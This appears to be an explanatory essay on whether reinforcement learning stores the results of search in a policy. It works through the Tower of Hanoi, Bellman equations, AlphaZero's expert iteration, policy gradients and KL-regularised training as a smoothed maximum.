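# Search, Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning: Whether Learned Policies Are Smoothed Search and What Makes a Model a Reasoner

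## Search, policies and learned models

A computer program can reach a decision by searching or by relying on what it has learned. A program that searches generates alternatives, evaluates them and chooses one, as a chess engine does when it examines possible continuations before each move. A program that relies on learning applies a rule it already has, usually a trained neural network, and gets its answer with little computation. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that produces such rules by trial and reward. The best-known game-playing programs combine search and learning, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write out their reasoning at length before answering a question in mathematics or programming.

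People who study these systems often make two claims about them. One is that reinforcement learning is search done in advance. Training explores many alternatives, and the trained network keeps the results. The other is that a system is reasoning if it searches over a learned model of its problem. The terms in both claims come from psychology, control theory and statistics, which developed largely separately, and they are easier to learn on a toy problem than on a language model. The Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, can illustrate nearly all of them.

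### Problem spaces and heuristic search

The small version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and three disks, which start on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole tower to peg C, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In an article on the psychology of problem solving, Anderson (1993) drew the puzzle's complete problem space, which consists of the possible states, the moves between them, the starting state and the test for a solution. There are 27 states, because each disk can be on any of three pegs and the size rule determines the order on each peg. Each state allows three moves, except the three in which the whole tower stands on one peg, which allow two. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

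Anderson traces this way of looking at problems to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs in the 1950s and had people think aloud while solving puzzles to study how they did it. In 1976 they wrote that to state a problem is to give a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and to solve it is to generate a candidate that passes the test. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that any system that solves problems by manipulating symbols does so by producing structures and modifying them until one is a solution. They offered it as a generalisation from twenty years of programs and experiments, and said explicitly that nobody had derived it from first principles. In 1980 Newell went further and proposed that problem spaces organise all of people's goal-directed symbolic activity, including reasoning.

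Search needs heuristics because blind search quickly becomes infeasible as solutions get longer. If every state offers b moves and the solution is d moves long, the search tree has bᵈ leaves, one for each possible sequence of d moves. For the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, b = 3 and d = 7 give 3⁷ = 2,187 leaves, exactly one of which is the seven-move solution. The true count is somewhat lower because the starting state offers only two moves. A computer can search this tree almost instantly. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves and the tree has roughly 10⁴⁸⁸ leaves, too many for any computer to search.

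But a big tree alone does not show that a problem is hard. Much of this tree is repetition, because ten disks have only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements. A program that records the states it has already reached can solve the puzzle easily.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding where to look next. Best-first search continues from whichever state seems closest to the goal. Means-ends analysis finds a difference between the current state and the goal and picks a move that reduces it. Heuristics can mislead. If a program scores states of the tower by the number of disks on peg C, the third move of the correct solution lowers the score, because the small disk has to leave C to make way for the large one.

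Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is no measure of its intelligence. They observed that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the day might examine a million. A player who knows the trick to the Tower of Hanoi does no searching at all. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along a fixed cycle (A to C to B to A, for three disks) and making the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. This works for any number of disks, provided the player reverses the cycle when the number is even. Newell and Simon also predicted that brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess, but IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on very fast search, beat the world champion in 1997.

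### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe the same puzzle in slightly different terms, calling a move an action. After each action, the environment returns the next state and a reward, which is a number. A reward of −1 for every move gives shorter solutions a higher total reward. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. A value function estimates the reward still to come from a state, or from taking a given action in that state.

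The optimal value function, as Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, define it, gives the highest expected total that any policy could collect after taking action a in state s. Writing it as Q, one can state the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ · maxₐ′ Q(S′, a′) ]

R is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and E is an average over any randomness in the environment. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, though it can be 1 for a puzzle that ends. The value of an action is therefore its average immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action in the next state.

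In the tower's starting state, moving the small disk to C has a value of −7, since six more moves are then needed to reach the goal, while moving it to B has a value of −8 because it wastes a move. If the values are correct, a policy that always takes the action with the highest value plays perfectly without looking ahead. One way to compute them is to fill a table of all 76 state-action pairs with zeros and repeatedly apply the equation to every entry. Each pass carries information about the goal back by one move, and the table is exact after eight passes. Silver and Barreto describe a large family of planning algorithms as variations on this method, in which a program alternates between evaluation (bringing the value estimates closer to the truth for the current policy) and improvement (changing the policy to favour actions with high estimated values).

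For larger problems, nobody can fill in the table because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A program can restrict the calculation to states reachable from the current one. Silver and Barreto point out that only a tiny fraction of chess positions can still arise from a given endgame, so solving the endgame may be far simpler than solving chess. Alternatively, a neural network can replace the table. It also provides estimates for states that never came up in training, but these aren't guaranteed to be good.

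### Planning with a model and learning without one

To apply the Bellman equation directly, a program needs to know what follows from each action. A model is whatever supplies that knowledge. For the tower it is simply the rules, which fix the next arrangement for any arrangement and move. Planning means using a model to look ahead. Where nobody has written the rules down, a program can train a predictor on its own experience, and the result is a learned model. (A language model is also a model and also learned, but the phrase "learned model" is about predicting the consequences of actions, and whether a language model contains such a thing is a separate question.)

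A model-free program learns the values of actions without a model that predicts where a disk will end up. It moves a disk, observes the result, and adjusts its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the state it reached. After enough games, its values can be as good as the planner's. But if the goal changes from peg C to peg B, the old values are useless, while the planner can keep its model and change the goal test.

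This gives some reason to prefer models. Young (2024) also argues in a doctoral thesis, from theory and experiments, that methods that learn a model can make better use of prior knowledge about the world's structure than methods that learn values directly. But *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, reports that search can harm performance even when the model is highly accurate, and that correcting overestimated values matters more than improving the model. This challenges the usual belief that the trouble lies in prediction errors that build up over many steps. A search takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high by accident. The paper's remedy is to train several value functions and use the lowest of their estimates.

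### Language models as policies

These terms fit a language model fairly well. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Beyond Imitation* (2026) writes the language model as a policy, with the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the new token. A language model that solves the tower writes out moves such as "small disk to C" one token at a time.

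The small branching factor does not carry over to text generation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the search tree for a 100-token answer has about 10⁴⁷⁰ leaves. *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 summer school tutorial by Anji Liu of the National University of Singapore, handles this by treating a whole step of reasoning as one move. The language model proposes a few candidate steps, and either the model or a separate verifier scores the unfinished solution. Scoring is the weakest part of this method. Predicting the next state is trivial, since it only means adding text, but no rules determine whether half an argument is good in the way that the rules of Go determine whether a position is won.

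Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic, code or Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The model samples many answers, the program rewards the correct ones, and an update makes the tokens in those answers more probable.

### Where "amortised" comes from

In bookkeeping, to amortise a cost is to spread it over many periods. The word has a similar sense in statistical inference, which here means working out how probable the hidden causes of an observation are. The exact probabilities are often too hard to compute, so statisticians choose a family of simpler distributions and adjust its parameters θ to approximate them as closely as they can.

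Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, distinguish two ways to adjust θ. Iterative inference starts afresh for each observation x and searches for the θ that maximises the fit L(x, θ). Amortised inference trains a single function f with parameters φ, usually a neural network, which takes x and returns θ directly. Training searches for the φ that maximises the average of L(x, f(x)) over a whole dataset. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later observation needs only one pass through the network. The variational autoencoder, a popular inference tool that Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, uses amortised inference. Because the network is trained to maximise the average fit, it may do worse on a particular x than a fresh optimisation would.

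Millidge and colleagues apply the distinction to reinforcement learning by treating the choice of actions as inference: they assume that the agent acted optimally and infer which actions it probably took. Planning is then mostly iterative inference, because the planner starts again from each state, and model-free learning is mostly amortised inference, because it produces a function that covers all states. A player who works out the tower's seven moves from scratch is using iterative inference, while one who has memorised a move for each arrangement is using amortised inference. They also suggest combining the two, starting from the quick amortised answer and planning iteratively only where that answer is poor.

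The definition of amortisation covers networks that map states to values as well as policies. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) trains only a verifier, which guides a search at answering time, and leaves the language model that proposes the steps frozen. This method still searches on every problem, so a paper with "amortised" in its title may describe a method that has not eliminated search.

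### The argument in three claims

With these terms the argument comes to three claims.

1. The storage claim: reinforcement learning stores the results of search in a policy.
2. The reasoning claim: a system that searches over a learned model of its problem is reasoning.
3. The structure claim: the structure of the problem space decides how far either search or a stored policy can get.

Many people hold the storage claim. Liu's version is that search makes a reasoner strong and reinforcement learning reduces the computation it needs. His evidence for the first part is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote a single chain of thought (the intermediate text before an answer), and 74% when Yao and colleagues (2023) ran a tree search over its partial solutions. GPT-4 is now an old system, and the search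 used many more calls than the single chain, so the figures show what extra computation can do for a fixed language model but not how much of the gain is due to the tree. Liu estimates that search takes dozens to thousands of calls per answer. He proposes training the policy on the good traces that search has found, so that the policy produces them directly and the next round of search also needs less computation. He takes this pattern from AlphaGo and its successors.

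Other papers describe it similarly. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses "policy amortization" to mean training a prompt-writing model until it does in one shot what used to take several rounds of critique and correction. A survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), counts learning to search, with planning that the language model has internalised, among the main ways reinforcement learning helps reasoning.

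It is harder to find people who hold the reasoning claim explicitly. Liu defines reasoning as inserting intermediate steps that recombine reusable operations, and treats search as a way of doing that better, which is not quite the same claim. RAP, a 2023 method by Hao and colleagues that Liu glosses as "reasoning as planning", is closer, and Newell's 1980 proposal is closer still. The reasoning claim is also in some tension with the storage claim. Someone who has memorised the right move for all 27 arrangements of the tower plays perfectly, but most people would hesitate to call that reasoning. If training can store all of the search in a policy, then on the reasoning claim the finished system reasons less than the process that made it, and anyone who holds both claims has to explain what happened to the reasoning.

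The structure claim is the oldest. Newell and Simon asked what would happen if solutions were scattered at random through a space. No searcher could then do better than any other, except by luck. Learning wouldn't help either, just as having opened a thousand combination locks doesn't help with the next one. At the other extreme is the Tower of Hanoi, where a two-line rule solves every size of the puzzle and no search is needed. Chess, mathematical proof and programming lie somewhere between these extremes. Newell and Simon conceded that they had no theory for predicting where most real domains lie, and could only build programs and see how far they got.

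## How reinforcement learning stores the results of search in a policy

In one family of programs, reinforcement learning literally stores the results of search in a policy. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, Go and shogi, searches before every move of its practice games, and its network learns to predict the moves the search chose. Most reinforcement learning involves no such search, so whether it also stores the results of search depends on what counts as searching and storing.

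### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, whose 2020 paper separated iterative from amortised inference, later extended the idea to optimisation in general in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a blog post from an AI safety company. Direct optimisation, like iterative inference, works on one case at a time. For a decision in state s, it computes

a*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

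where argmax picks out the action with the highest value.

Amortised optimisation, in the post's version, first needs a dataset of states with their solutions. Training then adjusts a network's parameters φ to minimise the average mismatch ℓ between each solution and the network's output:

φ* = argminᵩ E[ ℓ( a*(s), π(· | s; φ) ) ]

Here π(· | s; φ) is the network's probability distribution over actions in state s, and the average runs over the states in the dataset.

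Training can also do without the solutions, as in the 2020 paper, and raise the average value of the network's own choices:

φ* = argmaxᵩ E[ Q(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | s; φ)

Much of the trouble with the claim that reinforcement learning stores the results of search in a policy comes from confusing two kinds of training. Training a policy to copy solutions requires a solver to produce them, whereas training it to raise its average score requires only a way to score answers.

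With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best answer, whereas a network that copies solutions learns the best possible summary of its dataset, which doesn't help if the dataset lacks a good answer. Conjecture gives the example of chess, where a tree search can play as well as one likes with only the rules and a very large amount of computation, but a purely learned player needs millions of games. AlphaZero avoids the limits of a fixed dataset by using search to generate its own, and it generates a better one whenever the network improves.

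### Expert iteration and the AlphaZero loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this method expert iteration. A network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. A tree search, the expert, finds a better move in each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search, and the cycle repeats. How much the apprentice can improve in one round depends on how much better the expert plays. DeepMind independently developed the same cycle for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero.

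In AlphaZero the network takes a position s and produces two outputs. One is a prior P(s, a), the probability of each move before any search. The other is a value v(s), which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). To choose a move, the program runs hundreds of simulations, each of which starts at the current position and descends the tree built so far. At every position on the way down, it takes the move with the highest PUCT score:

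PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations returned after making this move. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. N(s) counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) counts those that took this move. The bonus starts larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search tries them more often. But √N(s) keeps growing, so a rarely tried move slowly becomes worth trying. The constant c sets how much exploration matters compared with value.

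A simulation descends until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position (expansion) and runs the network on it once to get a prior for each move and a value for the position. It then carries the value back up the path (backup), adding one to each visit count and updating each average. The value's sign flips at every move, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

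When the simulations are finished, the visit counts give a new policy for the position:

π_search(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

The program plays a move, searches again from the next position, and continues to the end of the game, which gives a result z. Training then minimises this loss over the stored positions:

loss = (z − v(s))² − Σₐ π_search(a | s) · log P(s, a) + λ‖φ‖²

The first term makes the value predict the result, the second makes the prior match the search policy, and the third discourages large weights.

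Suppose the prior gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that 100 simulations split 10/5/85 between them. The search policy is then 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. With c = 1, the exploration bonuses at the end are about 0.55, 0.50 and 0.01. The program always picks the move with the highest total of average value and bonus, which keeps the totals roughly level. Average values of about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.60 would therefore produce this split. The second move has a slightly higher value than the first but gets half as many visits, because its prior is half as large. Visit counts thus depend on both the prior and the values found by the search, which is one reason to describe MCTS as a regularised optimisation.

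In this example, the policy term of the loss is 2.07 before training and would fall to 0.52 if the network reproduced the search policy exactly. The gradient step changes the three moves' logits in proportion to −0.50, −0.25 and +0.75, the search policy minus the prior. If the position comes up again, the search explores mostly the third move from the start and can use its 100 simulations to look further ahead.

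This only helps if the search policy is better than the prior, which isn't guaranteed. In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo while on sabbatical, describes how search can make the policy worse. A program that resigns lost games early stops reaching endgames, and its network gets worse at evaluating them. The search then passes the bad values up the tree and replaces a good prior with a worse policy. Jang's remedy is to play perhaps a tenth of the games to the end. Running too few simulations can also produce a policy worse than the prior, because the search results are noisy.

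For a similar reason, a program that starts with no knowledge of the game gains little from search at first. It has to learn the values of late positions, where the winner is fairly obvious, before search can use those values to evaluate positions in the middle of the game.

### The Hex experiments

Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect a pair of opposite edges. They used a 9×9 board and first checked whether a network could learn to imitate a search's choices. They labelled 100,000 positions using plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned to predict the share of visits the search gave each move.

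The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network that learned the visit counts was stronger by 50 ± 13 points on the Elo scale used in competitive chess, and a 50-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. This is probably because the search divides its visits between moves that are about equally good, so training penalizes confusing them only slightly and concentrates on positions where a mistake matters. After training on three more batches of positions from its own play, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

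Putting the network back into the search as a prior produced a player that beat plain MCTS in 97% of games. The network halved the speed of the search, but this was a small disadvantage, since plain MCTS with twice as many simulations wins only 56% of games against the version with the original number.

The main comparison was between expert iteration and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, in the form DeepMind used for the first AlphaGo. REINFORCE makes the moves of won games more probable, without tree search. Both methods started from the same network, which had already learned from MCTS, and neither used a value network. Averaged over five training runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, and it improved at every round. The comparison measured time in network evaluations, which leaves out the computation for the random playouts in the tree search. It also did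 not include later policy gradient methods.

In a longer run, apprentices from late in training comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The apprentice is a network without search and the expert is a network with search, so this is very direct evidence that reinforcement learning stores the results of search in the policy.

The final system, with search, also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. It won 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. A newer version of MoHex, unavailable for the match, was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board.

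### Policy gradients as a kind of search

With REINFORCE there is no expert to copy. The policy makes a whole attempt τ, which is a sequence of states and actions, and gets a reward R(τ). Training tries to raise the average reward J(φ) = E[R(τ)]. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and from this it follows that

∇J(φ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; φ) ]

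The environment's probabilities drop out because they don't depend on φ, so the program doesn't need a model of the environment. It samples some attempts, computes the expression in brackets for each, and changes the parameters in the average direction.

This is a search of a crude kind. The sampled attempts are the alternatives and the reward evaluates them. The choice is gradual, since each update only shifts some probability towards the better attempts. The resemblance is closest when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as it often is in RLVR. Then the formula becomes

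∇J(φ) = p · E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; φ) | success ]

where p is the success rate. Apart from the factor p, this is the gradient one would use to imitate the successful attempts. In this case the program does find solutions, by generating and testing, and it does copy them.

Reinforcement learning finds solutions inefficiently, because nothing steers an attempt once it starts. On the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, a policy that picks legal moves at random produces the seven-move solution about once in 1,458 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. With ten disks, the chance of producing the shortest solution is about 10⁻⁴⁸⁸, so training can succeed only if the policy first finds a longer solution and then learns to shorten it. MCTS, by contrast, uses the result of each simulation to direct the next one.

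Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, showed that REINFORCE can also be used in place of a search tree. Their program copies its policy at the start of each game. Before each move, it simulates continuations, scores their final positions with a value network, and applies REINFORCE to the copy so that later simulations follow better lines of play. With 800 simulations per move in Hex, this was on average about 65 Elo points stronger than simulating with a fixed policy and only about 20 points weaker than MCTS. When they used each method as the expert in expert iteration, the methods ranked in the same order and the gaps grew during training.

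So the same formula can be used in a direct or an amortised method. A program is optimising directly if it makes these updates for one game and then discards them, and amortising if it makes them across all games and keeps them.

### Credit assignment and a target for every move

A reward at the end of an attempt doesn't show which actions led to it. Jang illustrates this credit assignment problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast with two evenly matched Go policies that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One policy wins 51 games, but in only one of those wins does it play a better move than it normally would, and the other results are due to luck. If training reinforces the winner's moves, it reinforces that one useful move along with thousands that teach the policy nothing.

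MCTS avoids the problem by giving the policy a target for every move. For each position, whether or not the game was won, the search produces a full set of move probabilities that is usually better than the network's own. The game's result z trains the value function but is not used directly in the policy target.

Suppose that the true average outcomes of the moves in the three-move example are 0.07, 0.11 and 0.60. Under the prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average outcome V is 0.135. The expected policy gradient push on each move's score is P(s, a) · (Q(s, a) − V), or about −0.039, −0.008 and +0.047. These pushes have the same signs as the −0.50, −0.25 and +0.75 from the search policy, but they are smaller. A larger learning rate could make up for the difference in size, but not for the noise. The policy tries the third move only once in ten attempts, and each attempt returns a single win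 or loss that also depends on hundreds of later moves.

MCTS can also miss good moves, because a move with a tiny prior gets a tiny exploration bonus. AlphaZero therefore mixes random noise into the prior at the current position during training.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares how much information a policy gets from learning whether an attempt passed with how much it gets from being given the right answer. For a task that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, his formula gives an average of about 0.011 bits for the pass-or-fail result and about 10 bits for the right answer.

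Researchers reduce the noise of policy gradients by subtracting a baseline from the reward, ideally the value of the current state, so that an action gets credit only for doing better than expected. This requires a good value estimate, which the tree search also needed. Jang also tried a hybrid that chose its moves with MCTS but trained only on the moves from games it won, according to the flashcards that accompany Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. Its progress stopped at a win rate of about 50% against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. This is one informal experiment, but it suggests that searching during training isn't enough if the network isn't trained to match the search's preferences.

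The per-move target is hard to get outside board games. PUCT relies on trying the same move many times and comparing averages, but Jang points out that a language model will hardly ever write the same reasoning step twice. Unfinished arguments are also hard to score. These difficulties help explain why language models mostly learn from rewards on whole answers, even though those rewards are noisy.

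### The objection that there is no solution to copy

Millidge defines amortising as learning from a dataset of solutions, but most reinforcement learning has no such dataset, which is one reason to doubt that it stores the results of search. Conjecture acknowledges this in its post, explaining that policy gradients estimate the direction of improvement "without ever computing the solution", usually with high variance, and that methods such as Q-learning use a proxy for the solution.

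Q-learning is a harder case for the claim. After each action, the program moves its estimate of that action's value towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the reward and next state it has just observed. Early in training, the value estimates on that side are mostly wrong. The program only makes its estimates more consistent with one another, one step at a time, without ever examining a line of play to the end or having a solution to copy.

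The usual reply is that all these methods perform policy improvement, and that tree search is a stronger version of the same step. Anthony and colleagues (2019) describe expert iteration as approximate policy iteration in which each improvement looks several moves ahead instead of one. Jang similarly likens MCTS, which plans over sequences of moves the program hasn't yet played, to Q-learning, which plans over sequences it has played.

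A policy can also learn from other policies instead of a search tree. For games such as StarCraft, where building a search tree is difficult, Jang describes using ordinary reinforcement learning to train several specialist policies, each to beat a different fixed opponent. The main policy then learns from the specialists' moves.

The reply is right about what the methods share, but it supports only a weaker version of the storage claim. If every procedure that improves a policy counts as search, the claim is true of all reinforcement learning but means only that training works by trial and error. A more informative test is whether the program had a better answer for a particular case before it changed the network. In expert iteration it did, and in policy gradient training with pass/fail rewards it did whenever an attempt succeeded. In Q-learning it generally didn't. But on a problem as small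 as the Tower of Hanoi, the finished Q-learning table can hold what a search would have found, even though no search produced it.

### Distilling search into robots and language models

Expert iteration is now used well beyond board games. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot arm that packs objects onto a shelf. The arm's initial policy came from demonstrations of moving single objects, which don't teach it to leave room for later ones. During training, MCTS in a physics simulator searches for whole packing sequences. Grasps and placements vary continuously, so the search can't list every action. Instead, it adds new branches at a state as it visits that state more often.

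In simulation, the finished system packed the shelf 80% of the time on layouts it had not trained on. A reinforcement learning method without tree search succeeded 20% of the time, and a version that replaced MCTS with a simpler greedy search during training succeeded 6.7% of the time. On a real robot, the finished system succeeded in two of three trials.

The system stores the results of search in two networks. The policy trains on every feasible action in the tree, including those that led nowhere, and a value function learns which actions tend to end in success. Over successive rounds of distillation, the policy's success rate without the value function rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. To reach 80%, the system has to sample several candidate actions and take the one with the highest value. This is still a small search, although it uses no tree or simulator and Saha and colleagues describe the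 finished system as running without search.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, transfer the results of search from game programs to language models. They train MuZero-style programs (MuZero is AlphaZero's successor and searches over a learned model) on four small games: Connect Four, Domineering and simplified versions of Othello and chess. In each recorded position, the program runs 50 simulations and saves its chosen move, the main alternative, likely replies and the value estimates. Software replays these lines under the game's rules, discards any it can't reproduce, and turns the rest into written explanations.

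A language model then learns from the explanations. In the more successful of two training methods, the student model is given only the rules, the board and the legal moves, and generates its own answer. A frozen copy of the same model is also given the explanation. At every token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. Like MCTS in AlphaZero, this provides a target at every step instead of one reward at the end. However, the targets come from a language model given an explanation of a search, not from a search over text. The student also does not guide the game programs, so what it learns does not improve their search.

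Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, improved its win rate on 15 unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training data contained no mathematics. Molfetta and colleagues also ran a control in which the explanations came from a bot that follows fixed rules and never searches. Trained on these explanations, the model reached 35% on the games and 33.9 in mathematics, so most of the gain in mathematics didn't depend on search. Some of it may come from practice at giving answers in the required format, which a base model has had little of.

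The larger models tested benefited less. Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on went from 74.9 to 75.0 in mathematics and from 53.7% to 62.7% on the games, where it scored 55.8% with the rule-following bot's explanations. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse at mathematics, and did as well on the games with the bot's explanations as with those from search.

Training the student to reproduce the written explanations directly was much riskier. The thinking version of Qwen3-8B fell from 53.7% to 16.4% on the games, mostly because it stopped producing legal moves. The explanations cover positions that the game programs reach, but a weaker player soon reaches others. Anthony and colleagues dealt with the same mismatch in Hex by collecting further positions from the network's own games.

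## In what senses a learned policy is a smoothed search

A search ends by choosing one option. A chess engine plays one move, and a program that samples sixteen answers and checks them returns one. A trained policy instead gives probabilities, and each training update shifts them only slightly. A learned policy can therefore be called a smoothed search, but the phrase has at least three possible meanings.

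A policy can be smoothed over actions, spreading its probability across several of them, whereas a search would take the best one. Its training objective can be smooth, because training maximises an average, whereas a search takes a maximum. It can also be smoothed over states, because one network handles all of them and tends to treat similar ones alike. A policy can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a policy stored as a table, with a separate row for each of the 27 arrangements of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, is not smoothed over states but may still spread its probability over several moves.

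### The KL-regularised optimum

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Call that starting model the reference policy, π_ref, and let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to problem x. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the answers come from π. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours answers that π_ref seldom gives. The coefficient β sets the price of divergence in units of reward.

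The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting an exponential tilt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

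The link with search appears when β shrinks. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). If y₁ scores 0.1 higher, this factor is about 1.1 at β = 1, about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the best answer that the reference policy can produce. If several answers tie, they keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for right-or-wrong rewards, where the limit is the base model restricted to its correct answers. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged.

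The optimal score, β log Z, changes in the same way, from the reference policy's average reward at large β to the highest available reward at small β. For a single problem, the KL-regularised optimum is therefore a smoothed maximum in an exact sense, and β controls the amount of smoothing.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

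This separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One method is to train a network towards the posterior. Another is to sample from the unchanged base model and discard the answers that fail a test, which Korbak and colleagues give as the simplest example of inference at answering time. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, sampling until an answer passes takes ten attempts on average, and the surviving answer has exactly the distribution that the tilt approaches as β goes to zero. A perfectly trained network would produce an answer from that distribution in one attempt. The search and the training have the same target, which gives the storage claim a precise meaning for this kind of search.

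The Bayesian reading has limits. Exponentiating the reward to treat it as evidence is a modelling choice, as is the value of β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account didn't yet explain why, in experiments, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The network may also be unable to represent the posterior, in which case training finds only an approximation.

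Many training runs don't use this objective. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent RLVR methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes to the policy. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. A simplified case suggests why. If each update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(η · r) and rescales, with no penalty, then after t updates the policy is exactly the tilt with β = 1/(ηt). Ordinary gradient updates to a network follow that path only roughly, so the formula is an approximation for models trained without a penalty.

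A policy that acts one step at a time can also undervalue a route if it conditions its first choice on success but assumes that later choices will follow the prior. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, give the example of a mountain race with two routes. The ridge route has a fork where one branch always leads to success and the other ends in a chasm. The forest route succeeds with probability 3/4 whichever way the runner turns. A prior that chooses at random succeeds half the time on the ridge, so conditioning the first choice on success gives the ridge a probability of only 0.4. But a runner who also conditions the second choice on success always avoids the chasm, which makes the ridge the better route.

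The conditioned policy averages over mistakes it will no longer make. A search that works backwards from the finish picks the ridge immediately, but a policy trained repeatedly on its own successful runs shifts towards it slowly, choosing the ridge with probability 0.40 after one round, 0.47 after two and about 0.90 after ten. Karwowski and Douglas prove that in deterministic settings this retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature, which is the role β plays in the tilt.

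### What AlphaZero's visit counts approximate

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the visit counts from AlphaZero's search approximate the solution to a regularised objective, although AlphaZero's designers didn't derive the search rule from one.

Suppose there are K legal moves and the search has run N simulations, n(a) of which tried move a. For convenience Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move, so that the search policy is π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (K + N). The exploration bonus in the PUCT score can then be written as λ · P(a) / π̂(a), where P(a) is the prior and λ = c · √N / (K + N). The search keeps the totals of value and bonus close to a common level, α. If they were exactly level, every move would satisfy

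Q(a) + λ · P(a) / π(a) = α, so π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

This is also the policy that maximises the average value minus λ · KL(P ‖ π).

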